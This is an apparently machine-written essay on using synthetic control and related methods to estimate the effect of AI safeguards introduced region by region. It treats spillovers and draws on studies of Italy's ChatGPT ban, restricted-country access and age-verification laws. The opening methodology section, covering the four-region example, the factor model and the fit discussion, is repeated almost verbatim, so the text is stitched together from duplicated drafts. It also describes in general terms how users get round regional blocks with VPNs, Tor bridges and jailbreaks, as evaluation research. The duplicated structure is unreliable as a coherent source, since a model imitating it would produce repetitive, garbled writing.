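# Synthetic control when the treatment spills over: estimating the effect of AI safeguards introduced region by region

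## How synthetic control builds a comparison and what it assumes

Synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy or event on one large unit, such as a country, a state or a company's market in one region. The analyst compares that unit with a weighted average of units that did not have the policy, choosing the weights so that the average follows the unit closely beforehand. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. Economists developed the method for cases with a single treated unit and no obvious close match. According to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), researchers have used it thousands of times since.

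Before synthetic control, researchers doing this sort of study mostly picked their comparison by hand. In 1990 the economist David Card studied how the arrival of a large number of Cubans in 1980 affected unemployment in Miami by comparing the city with the average of four other American cities. In *Using Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) criticizes such studies for often justifying their choice of comparison with informal claims of similarity. He adds that when the units are a few regions or countries, no single one may make a good comparison.

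Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, replaced the judgement with a calculation. They estimated how much terrorism by the Basque separatist organisation ETA had damaged the Basque economy. Spain as a whole was a poor comparison, because in the 1960s the Basque Country was far more industrial and far richer, with output per head of 5,285 dollars (in 1986 prices) against 3,633. So they used an algorithm to weight the 16 other Spanish regions so that their average resembled the Basque Country. Catalonia (0.85) and Madrid (0.15) received almost all the weight, and this "synthetic" Basque Country had an output per head of 5,271 dollars. Output per head followed a similar path in the real and synthetic regions until 1975, when ETA's campaign became large-scale. Through the 1980s and 1990s, it was about 10 percent lower in the real one.

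In 2010 Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller gave the method a statistical model and a significance test in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, using California's tobacco programme as their case. In 2015 they published a study of German reunification. These two papers and Abadie's 2021 guide to practice are still the standard account of the basic method.

### An example with four regions

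A company runs an AI system in regions A, B, C and D, which have equal numbers of users. It switches on a safeguard in region A only. A safeguard is a measure intended to reduce harm from the system, such as a filter or an age check. The outcome is the number of harmful incidents per 100,000 users a month, which would be 40 in every region without the safeguard.

Region A is the treated unit, and B, C and D are the donors that make up the donor pool. Suppose the mix that best tracks A's past is 50% B, 30% C and 20% D. Synthetic A then has 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 40 incidents. If the safeguard truly prevents 10 incidents, A has 30 and the gap is 30 − 40 = −10. This estimate is correct because nothing the company did in A changed the figures in B, C or D.

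The difficulty is that nobody ever observes A's 40. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes: each unit has one outcome for each course events might have taken, and the data reveal only one of them. Number the units so that unit 1 is the treated one and units 2 to $J+1$ are donors, and let the intervention begin after period $T_0$. Write $y_{1t}(1)$ for the treated unit's outcome in period $t$ with the intervention, and $y_{jt}(0)$ for the outcome unit $j$ would have had if no unit had received it. That second quantity is the counterfactual. The effect in period $t$ is

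$$\tau_t = y_{1t}(1) - y_{1t}(0),$$

and since the first term is in the data, the whole problem is to estimate the second. Synthetic control estimates it by a weighted average of what the donors actually did, $Y_{jt}$:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

In its simplest form the method picks the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t \le T_0} \Big( Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt} \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

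For each period before the intervention, synthetic control squares the difference between the treated unit and the weighted average. It chooses the weights that make the sum of these squares as small as possible. The smaller this minimum sum, the better the pre-treatment fit.

Most applied work matches on other characteristics too. Abadie and Gardeazabal used investment, population density, industry mix and schooling alongside output per head. The minimisation then includes $k$ such predictors, and a number $v_h$ sets how much each one matters. The analyst can set these numbers from prior knowledge, or choose them so that weights fitted on the first half of the earlier period predict the second half well. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* lists as a misconception the idea that the extra predictors can be skipped when past outcomes alone already give a close match. Abadie keeps them because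 any known predictor left out becomes one more hidden influence that past outcomes have to capture on their own.

The two constraints on the weights keep the synthetic unit within the range of the real donors. An ordinary regression also combines donors using weights, but some of those weights can be negative, so it can appear to match a unit perfectly even when none of the donors resemble it. The constraints also tend to give most donors a weight of zero, as in the Basque study, so readers can see which places the comparison uses and question whether they are suitable. Because the synthetic unit is an average of donors, the outcome should normally be a rate or a price. Averaging raw incident counts from regions of very different sizes would not be meaningful.

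The weights depend only on data from before the intervention, so an analyst can compute and publish them before any results exist. Doing this removes one opportunity to adjust the analysis toward a preferred answer.

### Why a good earlier fit counts as evidence

Tracking A in the past is useful only if it means tracking what A would have done later. The usual argument for this runs through a factor model, in which shared shocks drive every unit's outcome and each unit has its own sensitivity to them:

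$$y_{jt}(0) = \delta_t + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a common shock that moves all units by the same amount, $\lambda_t$ stands for one or more factors that change over time, $\mu_j$ holds unit $j$'s loadings (its sensitivities to those factors), and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise particular to one unit and period. Abadie and colleagues include a further term for observed characteristics, which works the same way. Subtracting the synthetic unit from the treated one gives

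$$y_{1t}(0) - \sum_j w_j y_{jt}(0) = \lambda_t \Big( \mu_1 - \sum_j w_j \mu_j \Big) + \Big( \varepsilon_{1t} - \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_{jt} \Big).$$

The common shock cancels because the weights sum to one. If the weighted average of the donors' loadings equals the treated unit's loadings, the factors also cancel, whatever values they take later, and only noise remains.

In the four-region example, users everywhere might discover a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets the system past its refusals) in the month after the safeguard starts. If it adds 20 incidents in B, 10 in C and none in D, synthetic A rises by 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 13, to 53. If the jailbreak also adds 13 incidents in A, A has 43 incidents with the safeguard and would have had 53 without it. The estimate is still −10, even though the jailbreak added a different number of incidents in each donor region.

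Researchers can't observe the loadings, so they can't match on them directly. But a synthetic unit with the wrong loadings could follow the treated unit through years of ups and downs only if the noise cancelled the mismatch period after period, which becomes less plausible as the record lengthens. Abadie and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a bound on the bias. Once the pre-treatment period is long, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of its length, so four times as many months halve it. The bound grows with the size of the noise, the number of hidden factors and the number of donors, since a bigger donor pool offers more ways to match noise by accident.

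The bound assumes that the weights reproduce the treated unit's past exactly. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) notes that a perfect match is also key to the result that matching weights carry over to later periods. Real matches are approximate, and then a longer record may not help. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Ferman and Pinto that if the hidden factors are related to which unit gets the intervention, the bias can persist however many earlier periods there are. This condition roughly holds when a company starts its safeguard in the region where incidents are rising fastest.

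A synthetic control can match the past very closely and still mislead. With twelve months of data and thirty donors, some mix will fit the past well whatever the loadings are, and sensitivities can also change. *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) reduces the requirements to two. There must be a single best set of weights before the intervention, and those same weights must be right afterwards. Data from before the intervention provide evidence about the first requirement but cannot establish the second.

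A factor may also have been dormant before the intervention. If nothing like the jailbreak had happened before, the earlier months contain no information about how strongly each region reacts to jailbreaks, and weights that fit those months perfectly could be badly wrong once it happens. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) considers shared shocks of this general kind. It gives each unit its own exposure to a shot that the analyst can measure, so the analyst can at least observe how the shock develops after the intervention.

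In *The inclusive synthetic control method*, Di Stefano and Mellace (2026) call a good fit before treatment "neither necessary nor sufficient" for getting the counterfactual right without further structure. I don't think that is a reason to ignore the fit.

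## How synthetic control builds a comparison and what it assumes

Synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy or event on one large unit, such as a country, a state or a company's market in one region. The analyst compares that unit with a weighted average of others that did not have the policy, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the unit's outcomes before the policy began. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. Economists developed the method for cases with a single treated unit and no obvious match to compare it with. According to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), researchers have used it thousands of times since.

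Before that, researchers mostly picked their comparisons by hand. In 1990 the economist David Card studied how the arrival of a large number of Cubans in 1980 had affected unemployment in Miami, comparing the city with the average of four other American cities. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, objects that such choices often rest on informal claims of similarity, and that when the units are a few regions or countries, there may be no single one that makes a good comparison.

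Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, calculated a comparison instead of choosing one by judgement. They wanted to know what terrorism by the Basque separatist organisation ETA had cost the Basque economy. Spain as a whole was a poor comparison because in the 1960s the Basque Country was far more industrial and far richer, with output per head of 5,285 dollars (in 1986 prices) against 3,633. So they built a "synthetic" Basque Country as a weighted average of the 16 other Spanish regions. Only Catalonia (0.85) and Madrid (0.15) received any weight, and the synthetic region's output per head was 5,271 dollars. Output per head in the real and synthetic regions moved together until 1975, when ETA's campaign became large-scale. Through the 1980s and 1990s, it was about 10 percent lower in the real region.

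Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller gave the method a statistical model and a significance test in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), using California's tobacco programme as their case. In 2015 they applied the method to German reunification.

### An example with four regions

A company runs an AI system in regions A, B, C and D, which have equal numbers of users. It switches on a safeguard in region A only. A safeguard is a measure intended to reduce harm from the system, such as a filter or an age check. The outcome is the monthly number of harmful incidents per 100,000 users. Without the safeguard, each region would have 40 incidents per 100,000 users a month.

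Region A is the treated unit, and regions B, C and D are the donors, which together form the donor pool. Suppose the mix that best tracks A's past is half B, three tenths C and two tenths D. Synthetic A then has 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 40 incidents. If the safeguard prevents 10 incidents in A, A has 30, and the gap is 30 − 40 = −10. This estimate is correct because nothing the company did in A changed the figures in B, C or D.

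The difficulty is that nobody ever observes A's 40. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes: each unit has one outcome for each course events might have taken, and the data reveal only one of them. Number the units so that unit 1 is the treated one and units 2 to $J+1$ are donors, and let the intervention begin after period $T_0$. Write $y_{1t}(1)$ for the treated unit's outcome in period $t$ with the intervention, and $y_{jt}(0)$ for the outcome unit $j$ would have had if no unit had received it. That second quantity is the counterfactual. The effect in period $t$ is

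$$\tau_t = y_{1t}(1) - y_{1t}(0),$$

and since the first term is in the data, the whole problem is to estimate the second. Synthetic control estimates it by a weighted average of the donors' observed outcomes, $Y_{jt}$:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

In its simplest form the method picks the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t \le T_0} \Big( Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt} \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

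Synthetic control chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the treated unit and the weighted average across all periods before the intervention. The pre-treatment fit is how closely the two agree over those periods with the chosen weights.

Most applied work matches on other characteristics too. Abadie and Gardeazabal used investment, population density, industry mix and schooling alongside output per head. The minimisation then uses a list of such predictors, each with a number for how much it matters. The analyst can set these numbers from prior knowledge, or choose them so that weights fitted on the first half of the earlier period predict the second half well. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* lists as a misconception the idea that the extra predictors can be skipped when past outcomes alone already give a close match. Abadie keeps them because any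 known predictor left out becomes one more hidden influence that past outcomes have to capture on their own.

The two constraints on the weights keep the synthetic unit inside the range of the real donors. An ordinary regression also uses a weighted combination of donors, but some of its weights can be negative, so it can appear to match a unit perfectly even when that unit resembles none of them. The constraints also tend to give most donors a weight of zero, as in the Basque study, so readers can see which places the comparison uses and dispute the choice. The outcome should normally be a rate or a price, because an average of raw incident counts from regions of very different sizes would not be meaningful.

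The weights depend only on data from before the intervention, so an analyst can compute and publish them before any results exist. Doing so removes one opportunity to adjust the analysis toward a preferred answer.

### Why a good earlier fit counts as evidence

Tracking A in the past is useful only if it means tracking what A would have done later. The usual argument for this runs through a factor model, in which shared shocks drive every unit's outcome and each unit has its own sensitivity to them:

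$$y_{jt}(0) = \delta_t + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a common shock that moves all units by the same amount, $\lambda_t$ stands for one or more factors that change over time, $\mu_j$ holds unit $j$'s loadings (its sensitivities to those factors), and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise particular to one unit and period. Abadie and colleagues include a further term for observed characteristics, which works the same way. Subtracting the synthetic unit from the treated one gives

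$$y_{1t}(0) - \sum_j w_j y_{jt}(0) = \lambda_t \Big( \mu_1 - \sum_j w_j \mu_j \Big) + \Big( \varepsilon_{1t} - \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_{jt} \Big).$$

The common shock cancels out of the difference between the treated unit and the weighted average of the donors, because the weights sum to one. If the donors' weighted loadings equal the treated unit's loadings, the factors cancel too, whatever they do later, and without any treatment effect only noise remains.

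In the four-region example, users everywhere might discover a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets the system past its refusals, in the month after the safeguard starts. If it adds 20 incidents in B, 10 in C and none in D, synthetic A rises by 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 13, to 53. If it also adds 13 incidents in A, then A would have had 53 without the safeguard and has 43 with it. The estimate is still −10, even though the jailbreak affected each donor differently.

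Researchers can't match on the loadings directly because they can't observe them. But a synthetic unit with the wrong loadings could follow the treated unit through years of ups and downs only if noise cancelled the mismatch period after period, which becomes less plausible as the record lengthens. Abadie and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the bias. Once the pre-treatment period is long, the bound shrinks with the square root of its length, so four times as many months halve it. The bound grows with the size of the noise, the number of hidden factors and the number of donors, since a bigger pool offers more ways to match noise by accident.

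The bound assumes that the weights reproduce the treated unit's past exactly. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) also treats a perfect match as key to the result that the weights carry over to later periods. Real matches are approximate, and in that case a longer record may not help. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Ferman and Pinto that the bias persists even as the number of earlier periods grows if the hidden factors are related to which unit gets the intervention. A company is in roughly this position if it starts its safeguard in the region where incidents are rising fastest.

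Even an excellent match can mislead, because with twelve months of data and thirty donors, some mix may fit the past well whether or not its loadings match the treated region's. Loadings can also change over time. *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) reduces the requirements to two. A single set of weights must be best before the intervention, and the same weights must be right afterwards. Data from before the intervention can help assess the first requirement but cannot establish the second.

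A factor may also have been dormant before the intervention. If nothing like the jailbreak had happened before, the earlier months don't show how strongly each region reacts to jailbreaks, and weights that fit those months perfectly could be badly wrong once the jailbreak occurs. The problem is somewhat less severe when the analyst can measure the shock, because they can then at least see how it changes after the intervention. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) works with this case.

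Di Stefano and Mellace (2026) write in *The inclusive synthetic control method* that, without further structure, a good fit before treatment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reproducing the counterfactual. A poor fit is still a reason not to use a synthetic control, as Abadie and colleagues advise. If the fit is good, researchers can go on to the harder questions.

### Difference-in-differences

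Difference-in-differences, an older and simpler relative of the method, compares the treated unit's change over time with the average change among the donors. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2026) treats it as the special case of synthetic control in which every donor has equal weight. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the intervention, the treated unit and the average donor would have changed by the same amount. In the factor model, this holds if $\lambda_t$ never changes, because each unit's hidden characteristics then add a fixed amount that the subtraction removes. Parallel trends fail in the jailbreak month. Suppose all four regions had 40 incidents the month before. A rises by 3, to 43, while the donors' unweighted average rises by 10, to 50, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect at −7. This estimate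 misses 3 incidents because A's sensitivity to the jailbreak differs from the average donor's.

### The placebo test

An ordinary standard error can't be computed from a single treated unit. The placebo test instead measures how often the method finds a gap as large as the treated unit's in places that weren't treated. Abadie and Gardeazabal ran it on one region, Catalonia, building a synthetic version from the rest of Spain without the Basque Country. The synthetic Catalonia matched the real one until the late 1980s, after which the real one was about 4 percent higher.

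Abadie and colleagues made the exercise systematic by treating each donor in turn as if it had received the intervention on the same date. They build a synthetic version of the donor from the other units and record the gap between the two. Some units are hard to match even before the date, so the researchers divide each unit's squared gap after the date by its squared gap before it. The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's. California had the largest ratio among 39 states, so its p-value is 1/39, or 0.026.

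The p-value from the placebo test compares California's result with a benchmark in which every state was equally likely to act. California was not chosen by lottery, so this is not a classical randomisation test. Small donor pools also limit the test. With four regions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, however large the drop in A. If A serves as a donor in the placebo runs, a real fall in A's incidents lowers synthetic B and makes it look as though B's incidents had risen.

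### What has to hold

The no-anticipation assumption requires that every unit's outcome before the start date be what it would have been with no intervention coming. If the company announces in March a safeguard that starts in May, and people who meant to misuse the system leave in April, then April's outcome is already affected. The analyst can correct for this by moving the start date in the data back to before the announcement. Abadie points out that this does little harm if it is unnecessary, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period and the estimates for the extra months will be near zero.

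The treated unit must also lie within the range of its donors. If A had been at 70 while B, C and D moved between 30 and 50, no weighted average of them could have matched it. The online textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* describes this as the assumption most likely to fail without the analyst noticing, because the optimiser returns the closest mix it can find even when that mix fits poorly. The Basque study had a mild form of this problem. Industry made up 45 percent of Basque output, the highest share in Spain, but only 38 percent in the synthetic region. Since terrorism coincided with a decline of heavy industry, a critic could blame the gap on factory closures. Abadie and Gardeazabal answered that industry's share had fallen by similar amounts in both regions (17 and 15 points), and that the gap widened after spikes in killings, which industrial decline would not explain. When only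 the level is out of range, an analyst can match on changes, or on deviations from each unit's own average.

A third assumption is that no new shock hits only some of the units. The jailbreak did not bias the estimate because it affected every region in proportion to a sensitivity the weights had captured. But suppose a local scandal drives some of the heaviest misusers in A off the system in the month the safeguard starts, cutting incidents by a further 4. A then records 26 incidents, the estimate becomes −14, and we can't tell from the data how much of that is due to the scandal. A shock to a donor can also bias the estimate. Abadie and Gardeazabal attributed Catalonia's 4 percent lead to the 1992 Olympic Games in Barcelona. Because Catalonia made up 85 percent of the synthetic Basque Country, they warned that its boom may have artificially widened the Basque gap in the 1990s.

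That leaves no interference: one unit's treatment must not change another unit's outcome. In the 2010 paper the assumption is implicit in the notation, which makes each unit's outcome depend on its own treatment alone. Cao and Dowd write it out in full, letting every outcome depend on the whole list of who has the intervention and who does not. The direct effect on unit 1 is then

$$y_{1t}(1,0,\ldots,0) - y_{1t}(0,0,\ldots,0),$$

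and the same subtraction for a donor gives its spillover effect. No interference means that every donor's spillover effect is zero, or in other words that every donor is clean.

Abadie and Gardeazabal raised the concern in 2003 that Basque terrorism might have affected the other Spanish regions in their comparison. It might have damaged those regions' reputation with foreign investors, making the estimated economic loss too small, or diverted investment to them from the Basque Country, making the estimate too large. They argued that both effects were probably minor.

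Pre-treatment fit cannot show whether the intervention affected the donors. Di Stefano and Mellace split the error in the estimated counterfactual into two parts. The first depends on how closely the weighted donors would have matched the treated unit if the intervention had affected nobody, and the second comes from the intervention's effects on donors that carry weight. Pre-treatment fit is evidence only about the first part, because it is measured before the intervention has affected anyone. Once the safeguard starts in A, every month of data from B, C and D includes whatever effect it has on them.

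## Deciding which effect to estimate and where it can leak

A company that asks whether its safeguard worked could be asking about region A, about each of the other regions, about all four together, or about what would happen if every region had the safeguard. The answers are closely related if no region affects any other, but they can differ in size and even in sign if the safeguard's effects leak into other regions. The analyst therefore has to pick a question before choosing donors or fitting weights.

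### Four effects

The direct effect on A and the spillover effects on B, C and D all compare the same two situations: one where only A has the safeguard and one where nobody does. Adding them up gives the total effect of the rollout,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{J+1} \Big( y_{it}(1,0,\ldots,0) - y_{it}(0,0,\ldots,0) \Big).$$

Adding rates like this makes sense when the regions have equal numbers of users, as they do in the four-region example. Otherwise the analyst has to weight each region's rate by its number of users. The effect of treating every region compares a different pair of situations:

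$$\sum_{i=1}^{J+1} \Big( y_{it}(1,1,\ldots,1) - y_{it}(0,0,\ldots,0) \Big).$$

Suppose each of four regions, A to D, has 100,000 users and 40 incidents a month. The safeguard stops 10 incidents in A, but the people behind 4 of them cause the same harm in B instead. Monthly incidents fall to 30 in A, rise to 44 in B, and stay at 40 in C and D. The direct effect is −10, the spillover effect on B is +4, and the total effect is −6. A regulator responsible only for A would care about the −10, and B's regulator could reasonably object to the +4. The company, or a government responsible for all four regions, should care most about the −6.

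None of these numbers gives the effect of putting the safeguard everywhere. That effect depends on what the people who moved to B would do if B had the safeguard too, and the data from the rollout in A would be the same either way. If they would give up, every region would fall to 30 and the company would have 40 fewer incidents a month, which is four times the direct effect. If they would instead stay where they are and work out a jailbreak, each region would fall only to 34 and the company would have 24 fewer, which is four times the total effect.

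### What one rollout can reveal

Four regions allow 16 assignments of the safeguard, since each region either has it or doesn't. The company's data contain only two: no region treated, in the months before the start date, and only A treated, in the months after. Cao and Dowd conclude more generally that, without further assumptions about how alike the units are, researchers can't use such data to learn about outcomes under any other assignment.

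An analyst can hope to estimate the direct, spillover and total effects because they involve only the two assignments that occurred. But those assignments occurred at different times, so the analyst must still estimate counterfactuals. The direct effect requires one, for A, while the total effect requires one for every region the safeguard might have affected.

The analyst could estimate the effect of treating every region from A's result by assuming that regions don't affect each other and that all of them would respond as A did. Leakage violates the first assumption. The second isn't enough on its own, because the analyst still doesn't know how A's outcome would change once B also had the safeguard. A company that introduces a safeguard in stages, as the petition site Change.org did with an AI writing tool, has more evidence because it observes outcomes under more of the possible combinations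 of treated and untreated regions.

### Listing the channels

A practical way to find leaks is to ask what someone in A could do after the safeguard blocks them, and in which region's records that would appear. The same question applies to people the safeguard never touched, who might act on something they see or learn because A has it. For a digital product, this usually reveals at least four channels. The table gives the direction in which each channel moves the company's recorded incidents, compared with a case where nobody has the safeguard.

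| Channel | Recorded in A | Recorded in other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Users in A connect through a VPN in B | Falls | Rises in B |
| Users in A switch to another company's product | Falls | No change in this company's records |
| The safeguard stops users in A from harming people in B, and the company counts incidents where the victim lives | No change from these incidents | Falls in B |
| Users in B copy what users in A do | No change | Rises if a workaround spreads, falls if misuse goes out of fashion |

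A VPN (virtual private network) routes a person's internet traffic through a server somewhere else, so websites see the server's location instead of the person's. If the server is in another region, an incident is recorded there instead of in the person's region, even though the incident itself is the same.

When the units are regions of one company's market, users who switch to a rival's product don't contaminate any of the donors. But the harm continues in region A without appearing in the company's records, so the fall in the company's own count overstates what the safeguard achieved. The problem gets worse when the units are companies, because the rival that gains the users is also a likely donor, and its count rises.

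When harm crosses borders, a safeguard's measured effect in each region depends on whether the company counts harm by the victim's location or the user's. If scammers in region A use the system to write to victims in region B, a safeguard in A lowers harm in B. Counting by the victim's location records that reduction in B as a spillover, while counting by the user's location records all of it in A and leaves B's figures unchanged.

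Copying is the channel for which it is hardest to predict whether misuse in B will rise or fall. A safeguard gives people in A a reason to look for new jailbreaks, and any they publish may also work in B. But if people mostly learn misuse from examples that others post, fewer examples from A could mean less misuse in B. The company can also copy A's rule to every other region.

The list of spillover routes has to come from knowledge of the particular case. For California's cigarette tax, Cao and Dowd named two: smokers buying cigarettes in Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, and culturally similar states passing tobacco policies of their own. Buying across the border is like using a VPN to get around a regional AI safeguard. Sales fall in California and rise in Nevada, but Californians may smoke about as many cigarettes as before.

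### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block. They used generalized synthetic control, a variant that fits a factor model to the untreated units and uses it to predict the treated unit's outcome without treatment. Unlike the basic method, it doesn't require weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Their data covered 25 EU countries on working days from 13 March to 7 April.

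Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than predicted on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the working week. Google's index sets a search term's busiest moment at 100, so these points are not percentages of all Italian searches.

Because searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one, Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of people in Italy using its publicly listed entry points hardly changed (p = 0.856). The number using its unlisted entry points, called bridges, which are harder for firewalls to detect, rose by roughly 10 percent (0.094 in logarithms, p = 0.039). One would expect this if people were worried about a block. But it is a modest result from one country in one week, and the data don't show how many of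 these people were trying to reach ChatGPT.

The evidence on whether the ban harmed people is less clear. The 2023 paper compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half over the first two working days. There was no significant difference over the next three working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for a way round the ban and had then found one.

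That finding changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) redid the analysis in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, using over 36,000 users, adding Spain to the comparison and changing the measures of output. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users were about 10 percent *more* likely to produce something in the first two working days, while Italian users as a whole closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The estimates for VPN searches and Tor bridges are the same in both versions.

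Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They found that output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. This contradicts the 2024 result for inexperienced users and makes a complete recovery within days look unlikely. The studies used different periods, control countries and definitions of output, any of which could explain the disagreement. The sudden interest in ways round the ban seems much better established than the quick recovery.

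Bonabi and colleagues also tested two of the channels. If programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover, the ban should have reduced output less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects using those languages and by 8.5 percent in the others. Bonabi and colleagues considered the two figures similar and saw no sign of much switching. The gap is in the direction that switching would produce, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish whether it is real.

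To check whether VPN use had affected their estimates, they re-estimated the effects using only the first week of the ban, when they expected few people to be using one yet, and got similar results. But Italian searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban, which makes this check less reassuring.

VPN use leads to an underestimate of how much ChatGPT helps programmers, because some of the Italians who supposedly lost access still had it. It does not bias an estimate of what Italy's ban did, since the ban's effect includes people using VPNs to get around it. A company evaluating a safeguard usually wants the second kind of estimate, because people will try to get around the real safeguard too.

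### Scientists in countries without official access

Italy's ban lasted four weeks. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) covers countries where OpenAI had not allowed access to ChatGPT at all, including China, Russia and Iran. In the early months, opening an account required an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country.

They measured use indirectly, by having ChatGPT "polish" thousands of scientific abstracts written before its release and training a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, which overuse words such as "delve". By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22.3 percent of preprints from China, against 11.1 percent from countries with official access. Of the preprints posted before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged only 2 to 4.5 percent, and it showed no sign of a bias against the restricted countries that could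 explain the gap.

In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only major chatbot open to the public, use in restricted and permitted countries did not differ significantly. A gap opened later, but before the first major Chinese alternative became generally available at the end of August 2023.

Bao and colleagues' data firmly support the claim that a great many scientists got round the restrictions. They give less support to the broader conclusion that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Chinese scientists may have had more need for help with English, so their use of ChatGPT might have been even higher without the restrictions. Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and still found use 2.2 percentage points higher in the restricted ones. But those countries also differ in many other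 ways. Because the restrictions were in place from the day ChatGPT launched, there is no earlier period in which to match China to a synthetic control, and no way to see what the restrictions changed.

The workarounds can make a company's regional figures unreliable. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers and internet addresses, along with intermediary servers that forwarded requests. All of these make a user in China appear to be elsewhere. If OpenAI had counted use by country from its own logs, it would have attributed much of this activity to places where ChatGPT was legal.

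### Age checks on adult websites

American age-verification laws offer the most detailed evidence on where blocked activity goes. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 24 more states have followed. The laws require websites with a substantial amount of pornography to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, asked for proof of age in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from most of the other states. XVideos, its biggest competitor, is run from the Czech Republic and changed nothing. The situation resembles one in which a company adopts a safeguard region by region while a rival ignores it.

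Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) applied generalized synthetic control to state-level Google searches in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*. Three months after the age-verification laws, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than in the synthetic control, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main specification, but had already analysed Louisiana by then. They also re-ran the analysis under many other reasonable specifications. The preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports 3,200 estimates in all, which agree in direction with the hypotheses.

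The directions of the changes are convincing, but the percentages don't measure how much less pornography people watched. Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 48.1 percent rise for one site can't be compared with a 51 percent fall for another. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell, but searches for the word "porn" rose slightly in the states with laws, which could mean that people were watching more or that they were looking for a new site.

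Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could measure the total because they had browsing records. The research company Comscore pays about 550,000 American adults to install software that logs which sites they visit and for how long. The researchers compared devices in each newly restricted state with devices in states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after. They repeated this difference-in-differences design for each state and then pooled the results.

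They sorted the 25 most popular adult sites into those that restricted access and those that didn't. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there;
- about 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs;
- about 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- about 10 disappeared.

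Brown and colleagues inferred the 30 hours because Comscore's data don't show whether someone is using a VPN. If nobody had got round the block, time on the restricted sites would have fallen to zero, but time on Pornhub fell by only 54 percent. Some of the remaining time could come from people who landed on the page announcing the block, or from devices that the data place in the wrong state. Brown and colleagues argue that such errors are small, partly because the remaining time didn't shrink as people got used to the block. The panel also misses private browsing, consists mostly of desktop computers, and contains no minors, the people the laws were meant to protect.

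In the study, the size of the effect depends on which sites are counted. Time on Pornhub fell by about half, but time on the 25 sites together fell by about 10 percent. A website's own visitor count can fall much further than either. Pornhub reported 77 percent fewer visits from the UK after age checks began there in July 2025, according to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, which also described people turning to VPNs. A policymaker who treated a drop in visitor counts as the effect on viewing could be badly misled.

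### When only the record moves

Google locates searches by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and most companies that count users by region locate them the same way. A Texan who connects through a server in another state is therefore counted in that state instead of Texas.

This is worse for synthetic control than ordinary measurement error, because VPN users don't pick a location at random. To get around a regional block, they have to appear to be somewhere without one, which means either another country or one of the untreated regions that make up the donor pool.

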